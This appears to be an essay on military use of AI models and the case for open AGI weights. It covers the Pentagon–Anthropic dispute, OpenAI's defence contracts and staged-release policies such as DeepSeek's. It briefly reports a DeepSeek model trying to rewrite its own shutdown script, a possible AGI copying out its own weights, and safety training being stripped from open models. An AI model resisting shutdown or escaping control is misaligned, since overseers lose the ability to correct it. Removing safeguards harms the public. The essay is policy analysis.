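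Still, a serious argument for the term is that voters choose the government and can remove it, while a technology company answers to its shareholders. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, grant that this seems reasonable. But they object that national laws may fall short of international human rights standards, that governments sometimes ignore their own laws, and that a company that accepts the term in the United States will find it harder to refuse the same demand from a worse government.

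A developer that releases a model under a permissive licence has already allowed every government to use it for any lawful purpose. Allison-Hope and Levine quote draft rules for civilian AI contracts, under which a supplier would grant the US government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" for any such purpose. The Apache licence contains the same three terms and is broader because it does not mention lawfulness. The Pentagon could therefore use gpt-oss on the terms it was demanding from Anthropic without asking anyone. It would not get updates, hosting or help from OpenAI's engineers, and the published models are weaker than the ones OpenAI keeps, which is presumably why the Pentagon still wanted contracts.

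### OpenAI's agreement on classified networks

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" score.

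The contract language that OpenAI published alongside them is narrower. It permits all lawful purposes and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The former CIA lawyer concludes that the contract paragraph achieves effectively nothing.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the model only in the cloud, operates and updates its own filters, and has security-cleared staff working alongside the military. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not cover. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for one that is still connected, since a model in a distant data centre could choose its targets. OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies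 even if they later change, but the published wording gives a date only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

The surveillance terms drew a backlash, and the two sides agreed on stricter ones within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new terms prohibit deliberate tracking of "U.S. persons or nationals", including with personal data bought from companies. The former CIA lawyer notes that this phrase still leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners in the country temporarily. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement.

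Outsiders can check little of this because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract. The Pentagon reached similar agreements with seven other companies in May. Two months later, US Senator Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had released virtually no details of them.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A document The Intercept obtained lists what OpenAI was to deliver to the Pentagon, including "Mission Models" designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the clause appears in an expanded version of the 2025 contract. OpenAI and the government signed a separate document, dated 6 February 2026, agreeing to a version with the same number.

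OpenAI replied that it had rejected the phrase, that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Some days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

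The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing on the page marks this one as a draft. That makes the denials harder to accept but does not refute them, because officials could have sent the wrong file. The document is strong evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but it does little to show that OpenAI agreed to supply them. The later classified agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of that section's text.

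The meaning of "minimal refusal rates" is also uncertain, because the phrase could describe a model for a disease laboratory or one for choosing bombing targets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. But some refusals block work that hardly anyone would oppose. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic helped to fix this.

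The Pentagon's engineers could train the refusals out of their own copy of gpt-oss without putting such a request in writing, and the change would not appear in any contract.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic never refused military work as such. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had special models called Claude Gov since March 2025. By January 2026 the rules for these models allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". IIIM would refuse nearly everything on the permitted list. Anthropic's surveillance rule also protects only Americans.

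In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on surveillance and on killing without human control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill on its own, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This second argument grows stronger as models improve, even if they become reliable enough to remove his first objection.

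Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered, as he had before, to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

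The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March.

### The government's reasons

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, gave more detailed reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, and had become increasingly hostile in the press.

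Michael based the claim about an approval role on a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer under fire could reasonably see it as a veto.

He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a supplier about Claude's use in an operation. On a podcast, he said that after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid (Fortune, 2026). Amodei later told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use the executive had asked about, and the government did not dispute this in court.

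Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives a more careful version of the government's case. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but sees a danger in the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason for an army to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why a maker of civilian goods that also sells to the army should have to stop using Claude.

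### The rulings in California and Washington

The government designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It won in California on 27 August 2026. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law meant to be used against adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

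By then the government had largely given up its claim about sabotage. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government still said it did not trust the company, but the judge thought its conduct contradicted even that. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal determination, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and according to news reports the NSA began to deploy it.

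The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, took the opposite view. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in an active war. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

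Unpredictability alone cannot justify singling out Anthropic, because the models that replaced Claude are also opaque. The majority's position is stronger if judges should let the defence secretary decide whom to trust. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.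 The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

### What control over the model gave each side

Anthropic kept Claude's weights from the public, but it had much less control over the military copies than readers might expect with a closed model. The table compares this arrangement with OpenAI's two.

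| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified agreement | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Systems of the Pentagon and its suppliers | OpenAI's cloud deployment only | Any suitable computer |
| What the developer can monitor | Not the prompts or the risk scores that the software records | Forbidden uses, through its own filters, according to OpenAI | Nothing |
| Whether the developer can stop a forbidden use | Only by withholding future models or going to court | Yes, if its filters detect the use; it can also end the contract | No |
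| Limits on military use | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with some limits tied to existing law | Whatever the law allows |
| How the Pentagon gets permission | Negotiation | Negotiation | Download |

Anthropic would probably not have known if the Pentagon had used Claude for autonomous killing. In that respect, the Pentagon's copies of Claude were like downloaded weights. OpenAI says it kept far more technical control, yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and rejected Anthropic's. The government wanted Anthropic to sign terms allowing "all lawful uses", and it made the designation because Anthropic refused.

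Anthropic had leverage when it refused because the Pentagon wanted newer models as well as the copies it already had. A Claude model does not change after it is deployed, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. A military that breaks with the company is left with an ageing model while others get better ones. Michael himself said that the leading supplier changes every month, perhaps every week.

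The refusal did inconvenience the Pentagon, which had still not finished replacing Anthropic's models more than six months after the break. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models by September. Michael said that soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster, though he had a clear interest in saying so. The military continued its work with other suppliers, under contracts that permit what Anthropic had refused. Anthropic kept its own models out of the uses it objected to, which is all a single developer can promise, but it does not seem to have prevented any of those uses.

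Keeping control of the model also gave the government leverage over Anthropic. The company sold to agencies and contractors that the government could order to stop buying, and it told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The threat to use the Defense Production Act made sense only because Anthropic had something the Pentagon could not get elsewhere.

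If Anthropic had published Claude under the MIT licence, Hegseth would have had no reason to summon Amodei, because his engineers could have downloaded the model. Amodei could have refused only to help them use it or to provide the next version. A licence that banned military use, like Meta's, would have given Anthropic a little more bargaining power, because contractors' lawyers read licences, but Anthropic could have won at most damages from the US government.

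Publishing a model does not protect its developer from every kind of pressure. The United States has banned DeepSeek's products from many of its agencies, although anyone can download the models. The developer loses customers under such a ban, but the government also loses the use of the model, so a ban is a poor way to obtain one.

### Whether the dispute pushed the Pentagon towards open models

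A military that has just lost a supplier has reason to prefer model weights that nobody can withdraw. On 1 May 2026, two months after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced new agreements for classified networks with companies including Nvidia, which publishes its Nemotron models, and Reflection, a start-up that plans to release open models. TechSpot interpreted their inclusion as a push towards open-source AI. According to *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* (Jain, 2026), Michael called open-source models an important new vector for the Pentagon that same day.

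Michael's explanation for the deals fits this reading. He said that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model (Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reports that the official announcement mentioned preventing "AI vendor lock". But wanting several suppliers does not mean he wanted open ones. He also told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute.

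The replacements he named, ChatGPT and Grok, were closed models. American forces had shown interest in gpt-oss in 2025, before the talks with Anthropic broke down. The dispute probably made open weights more attractive to the Pentagon, but there is no good evidence that it caused the interest. Most of Claude's classified work seems to have gone to closed-model competitors that accepted the "any lawful use" term.

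The deals with the two open-model developers also involved more than downloading a model. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* reports that Reflection had not yet released a model to the public, so the Pentagon might receive private test versions. The Pentagon could get Nvidia's published models without a classified agreement but signed one anyway, presumably for help installing and running them on secret networks. A developer of open models can still refuse to give that help.

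## Whether aiming at human-level intelligence changes the case for openness

Open-source software lets users inspect a program, repair it and avoid depending on one supplier. Some researchers think openness matters even more for AGI because a monopoly on it would be dangerous. Others think AGI is the one kind of software nobody should publish. Both sides have to extrapolate from weaker models. The table lists each argument's assumptions.

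| Argument | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| For release: it prevents a monopoly | A state or company with sole control of AGI could dominate everyone else | Publishing the AGI gives others enough power to resist |
| For release: outsiders find faults | Developers overlook dangerous faults in their own systems | Outsiders find the faults, and corrections reach users in time |
| For release: secrecy fails anyway | Others will steal the system or build their own | They will do so soon, so withholding it gains little |
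| Against release: it spreads weapons skills | Many would-be attackers lack expertise | AGI supplies expertise in many fields and helps attackers more than defenders |
| Against release: nobody can undo it | Developers cannot foresee every dangerous use | Nobody can recall the copies once such a use appears |
| Against release: strong states gain most | The value of an AGI depends on the computers that run it | A few states and companies own most of those computers |

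### Monopoly and computing power

In *Open Source AI* (2008), Bill Hibbard argued that the people who design superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, much as elected officials act on behalf of voters. He thinks these designers will be strongly tempted to serve themselves, and that the public can guard against this only if the design is open. Goertzel's case for OpenCog starts from the same fear.

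Hibbard also rejects the comparison with nuclear secrets. An elite has reasons not to use nuclear weapons, since it would destroy part of the economy it lives on and lose legitimacy. But if it uses AI selfishly, it grows richer and stronger, and it can use the AI to stop anyone else from building one.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, shares the fear of a monopoly but does not propose open release as the remedy. He warns that whoever controls the first superintelligence might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to hold back competitors. In his view, modern democracy depends on no individual being able to easily defeat a majority of people who can communicate and coordinate, and superintelligence could change that.

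Publication is less certain to give everyone else enough power to resist. Bengio points out that training an AGI would take tens of thousands of specialised chips, which could afterwards run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers. The number of workers an owner can run therefore depends on how many chips it has. If each copy of a published AGI needs 8 chips, a state with 800,000 chips can run 100,000 copies and a university with 80 chips can run ten, although both have downloaded the same file.

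The gap may then widen, because the copies can do AI research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that within a year the state's copies make the software twice as efficient, while the university's copies improve it by 10%. The state can now do the work of 200,000 original copies and the university can do the work of 11, so the state's advantage has grown from 10,000 to 1 to about 18,000 to 1. The university would keep up better if the state published its improvements, but an army has little reason to publish them. In the earlier calculation about OpenCog, open release left an army's relative advantage unchanged, but that advantage could grow if the system can improve itself.

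Hibbard argued that democratic governments would win a race based on an open design because they control far more technological resources than any other institution. He meant this to reassure readers who worry about criminals and incompetent developers, but it will not reassure those who worry about armies, because the governments he expected to win command them.

A defender of openness can reply that the strongest states will have chips whether or not AGI systems are published, but other states would have no AGI to run on their chips unless those systems are published. Publication would greatly benefit a middle-sized country that could never afford to train an AGI but could buy enough chips to run one.

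Some security scholars doubt that a lead in AGI would be decisive. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a state with huge advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could not count on destroying all the rival's weapons first. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for any of them to exploit its lead. If they are right, the great powers will balance one another without open release. But a country without nuclear weapons would still be exposed, and so would citizens whose own government misused AGI.

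### Outside scrutiny and the pressure to race

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) argues that open-sourcing AGI would make a catastrophe less likely. Its main reason concerns "technical alignment", which it defines as making an AI behave in line with the intentions, values and safety requirements of its creators and providers. Open models let many more scientists work on this problem and give the wider community earlier warning of trouble. Hibbard adds that even a mathematical proof that an AI will stay friendly could contain mistakes, and that other mathematicians are most likely to find them if the proof is published.

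Scrutiny of this kind does little to prevent military use and may even encourage it. An army that retrains a published AGI and runs it on its own computers becomes its provider. Under the definition of alignment that Eiras and colleagues use, a perfectly aligned system would then follow the army's intentions. Commanders distrust weapons that behave unpredictably, so better alignment would remove one of their reasons for caution.

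Corrections also have to reach the people who run the system. Eiras and colleagues concede that one disadvantage of openness is that developers cannot roll back an open model or force users to update it. Hibbard's evidence that open communities behave well comes from his own 3D visualisation software, whose users surprised him with their generosity. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and visualisation software is of little use to anyone who wants to do harm.

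In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) considers openness about safety measures and about an AI's goals plausibly good for both present and future generations. He is more doubtful about openness in source code and science, because it could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first, but not if it has published everything and its rivals are only a week behind. Bostrom's central worry is that developers in a close race may accept a higher risk of catastrophe to go faster.

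Bengio similarly thinks that sharing methods for evaluating risks and building safeguards would reduce the danger, while sharing advances in capability would increase it. He admits that the two overlap, since an AI has to be more capable to predict harm well.

Kreps gives a different argument for transparency. She argues that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge their rivals' capabilities, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Even if Kreps is right, a developer could meet her concern by publishing test results without the weights. Rival states would then know roughly what the model can do, but outside researchers would lose the chance to study its inner workings, which is a real drawback.

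### Theft, leaks and irreversible release

Eiras and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a closed model will stay closed. Hackers can steal it, others can imitate it, and customers can leak it, as an early customer of the French company Mistral did with one of its large models. Some governments receive copies on their own premises, and the developer may be unable to take them back. Anthropic is in this position with the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

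*Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers that opposes release, makes much the same observation. It notes that people have often copied, leaked or stolen AI models, and adds that an AGI might send its own weights to outside computers. It draws the opposite conclusion to Eiras and colleagues, arguing that since AGI would be so hard to contain, nobody should build it until they can definitely keep it under control.

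Whether the risk of a leak justifies publishing now depends on how long the secret would last and how many people would get it. A theft might give one foreign intelligence service a copy after a year, while publication gives everyone a copy on the first day. That year could be very useful to civilians, for example to repair software flaws that the AGI had found. The delay would do less to prevent military use, because the developer's own government could probably buy or demand access in the meantime.

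A developer also cannot undo publication. The AI Frontiers essay reports that someone removed the safety training from Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees, and that uncensored versions appeared soon after each Llama release. A developer can sensibly respond by testing a model without its safeguards and publishing it only if the result is acceptable, but testers find only the dangers they look for. Users may also make an old model more capable years later by connecting it to better tools.

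### Expertise for many weapons at once

A published AGI would have the combined expertise of a nuclear physicist, a virologist and a computer security expert. The AI Frontiers essay compares releasing one to sending America's best experts in these fields to share their knowledge with North Korea. Defenders could use the AGI too, but the United States and its allies already have such experts and would gain less from it. Fearon likewise thinks AGI poses a greater threat by widening access to weapons of mass destruction than by leading to war between great powers.

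Eiras and colleagues reply that a lack of information seldom holds attackers back. Someone who wants a nuclear or biological weapon also needs controlled materials, specialised equipment and a way to deliver it, and governments restrict all of these. This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, because advice cannot replace enriched uranium, but less convincing for biological weapons, where an AGI could also help an attacker find suppliers, set up a front company and work out why an experiment had failed.

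The reply is now outdated on cyberattacks. In 2024 Eiras and colleagues saw no evidence that AI could discover new security flaws, though they acknowledged that progress might change this. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax stated that its M4 model had found numerous serious, previously unknown flaws in production-grade open-source code and had broken modern encryption schemes that no one had publicly reported breaking, according to Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

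Controls on materials restrain terrorists much more than armies, which often already have laboratories, explosives and missiles. A poor country's army is more likely to lack scientists and engineers, and a published AGI would be able to do their work. Open release could therefore narrow the gap between weak and strong armies in areas such as cyberwarfare, where an attack may need only a few copies of the AGI. It could widen the gap in areas such as autonomous air warfare, which would require factories and large data centres and so favour the richest states.

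### Why generality leaves less to withhold

The developer of a narrow tool can make it less useful to armies. An autopilot project can refuse to include the calculation for dropping a load on a target, as one ArduPilot member would have liked. A program trained only to recognise wheat diseases will not help an artillery officer unless someone retrains it.

Developers of a general system don't have this choice. Vaynman and Volpe note that an algorithm for running global supply chains can also coordinate a swarm of drones, and they describe AGI as inherently dual-use because it could adapt to almost any cognitive task. A model that plans deliveries to hospitals can also plan deliveries to a brigade, and one that finds patterns in thousands of medical papers can also find them in intercepted messages. If a developer removed these abilities, the system would no longer be a general intelligence.

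Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of how hard it is to remove even a fairly specific skill from a model. The company took cyberattack material out of the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made. The model probably kept most of its hacking ability because hacking draws on programming and logical reasoning, which Moonshot's civilian customers want.

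The test measured only hacking. It does not show whether the model became worse at military planning, logistics or intelligence analysis, and there is no obvious reason why it would have. A military hacking unit that downloaded the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

Filtering worked better in an experiment with a narrower target. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining much better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

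However, the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. A state laboratory with its own library could do this easily. The models were also small, so the experiment could not rule out that a much more capable system could work out some of the missing knowledge from neighbouring fields.

The two cases involved cyberattacks and dangerous biology, subjects that a filter can recognise. Military usefulness is not a distinct subject, because most of what an army would want from an AGI comes from the same text that makes it useful to a hospital or a bank. A developer could delete field manuals and books on strategy, but armies have their own copies and can retrain a model on them, much as EdgeRunner did.

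### Why armed forces value open models

Masao Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, examined what the Pentagon could gain from open models. The paper comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Dahlgren gives four main reasons:

- **More suppliers:** training large models costs so much that a few companies could come to control the market. Open models let smaller firms compete for defence contracts.
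- **Maintenance:** a military system needs retraining as conditions change. If the weights are public, the Pentagon can hire any competent firm to do this and does not have to return to the original developer.
- **Security:** the Pentagon can run an open model on its own computers without having to certify an outside developer, and more people can look for weaknesses in it.
- **Special uses:** engineers can adapt open models to tasks that large commercial developers neglect.

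Dahlgren illustrates the point about maintenance with a new Army assault aircraft. The Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower because it did not meet the open-design requirements, and chose a company that offered full access to the technical data needed for repairs. An army willing to pay that much to avoid depending on one manufacturer has good reason to want a model's weights.

He calls his evidence preliminary, but EdgeRunner's offline assistant and the PLA's requests for models that run on isolated networks have since supported his point about security, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has supported his point about suppliers. However, the Pentagon seems to have replaced Claude mainly with other closed models, so it probably still values performance and service more than access to weights for much of its work.

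Dahlgren argues that open models can help the Pentagon even when it does not use them, because their existence improves its bargaining position with closed suppliers. A developer who publishes a strong model for schools and hospitals therefore also helps the Pentagon negotiate a better price for a closed one. No licence term could prevent this, because the Pentagon can benefit without downloading the open model.

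### AGI in the arms-control "dead zone"

If developers cannot keep AGI from armies, governments might agree to limit what armies do with it. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about ordinary treaties because they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost identical and both are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks and aircraft, but to check an AI agreement they might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system, which would expose commercial and military secrets.

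The two authors propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable. Members would agree on markers such as special hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being excluded from valuable markets.

Open weights would make such a scheme harder to run. A military laboratory could download a civilian model, which has no military marker, and use it without adding one, so the scheme would depend on the state choosing to label its own systems. Markers in hardware look more promising because an army cannot download chips. Bengio also looks to hardware to verify treaties, since a few companies control important steps in making AI chips, but he notes that no reliable verification method exists yet.

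### American policy on open weights

The US government currently has more control over closed models than over open ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government could not have cut off access to a model whose weights were already public.

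In August the White House presented a framework for testing powerful models before release. Under the framework, makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would voluntarily submit them to the government. Open models from American companies are exempt, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency 新华网, adds that open models might have to undergo review later if their abilities improve sharply. In October the government had still not published the framework, and it remained unclear which models it covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

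The exemption is the opposite of what the risks would suggest, because a company can withdraw a hosted model after a mistake but cannot withdraw published weights. It makes more sense while open models are weaker than closed ones. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the best open models about 15% behind closed systems in performance and think they may continue to catch up. This justification would no longer hold if an open project built AGI.

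Chinese open models have met with more hostility in Washington. An article in Lawfare reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but says this is no reason to exempt open models from rules on reducing risk.

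Supporters of American open models also argue from competition with China. An article in Just Security warns that if the United States stopped developing them, Chinese progress would probably continue and the rest of the world would build on Chinese models. This is close to Meta's argument for Llama, and it gives the US government a reason to tolerate some misuse. But the government has not settled on a strategy. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security omits open-weight AI.

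### Chinese policy on open weights

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, which some observers took as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance development and security. Chinese law gives the two equal weight, and Webster notes that the next of Xi's four themes was to "ensure security and controllability".

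At about the same time, China's commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. It met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu over a month, and the talks also covered unreleased models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might come soon as Chinese models caught up with the leading closed ones.

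Limits of this kind would still leave the PLA with access, just as American export controls leave the US military with access. Governments are therefore unlikely allies for a developer who objects to all military use, even when they restrict a model's release.

### Staged and conditional release

A developer can publish some of its work and withhold the rest. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy under which it approves weights separately from its hosted service. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes the policy as an attempt to manage risk while keeping the benefits of open source. DeepSeek will rate each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The table follows the account in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A "red line" is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers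 unacceptable.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of red lines, measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Analysis that shows a safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

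The tests without guardrails address a real weakness of open release, which is that people who download the weights do not get the provider's filters. About a week earlier, the evaluator Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without those filters and in 12% of tests with them. If DeepSeek considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it can delay the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

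The levels depend on what other companies have already released. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a hacking test. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 needs special approval, but if a competitor publishes one that scores 75, DeepSeek's falls to L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment. Each release can be reasonable by itself, since it adds little to what people can already download, but developers using this rule could gradually publish something that none of them would have released first.

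The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own departments and invites outside experts when necessary. It relies on judgment rather than fixed numerical limits. More importantly, none of the four areas covers military use. A model that was excellent at planning an invasion could pass at L1 if it was no better than its rivals at hacking, biology, manipulation or escaping control.

MiniMax has tried a different kind of staged release with M4. Ma reports that the company restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a limited group of approved Chinese research institutions. This keeps those abilities from foreign armies more effectively than a licence term would. Whether it also keeps them from the PLA depends on which institutions MiniMax approves and what the government asks of it.

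Others want governments to set the conditions. Another article in Just Security recommends that governments assess open models one by one, because general export controls would force developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access. Özcan and colleagues propose combining technical safeguards with new standards and preparing society better for misuse. These proposals could reduce harm from criminals and terrorists, but they would not necessarily restrict a state that used a model lawfully for war.

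A developer that objects to military use could also use staged release to delay armies' access to a new model. It would at first offer the model only as a hosted service and refuse armies as customers, so they would get it later than everyone else. This would work only until the developer published the weights, and the delay would matter most while AI was improving quickly.

Bengio suggests that a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries, under multilateral control, could develop AGI as an alternative to both publication and national monopoly. No single government or company would control it. This responds to Hibbard's fear of a small elite without giving everyone weapons expertise. Because the laboratories would keep the weights, their founding treaty could forbid military use and give inspectors specific sites to check. But governments would have to pay for the laboratories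 and agree to the ban, and Bengio himself wants national security to become a more central goal of AGI development.
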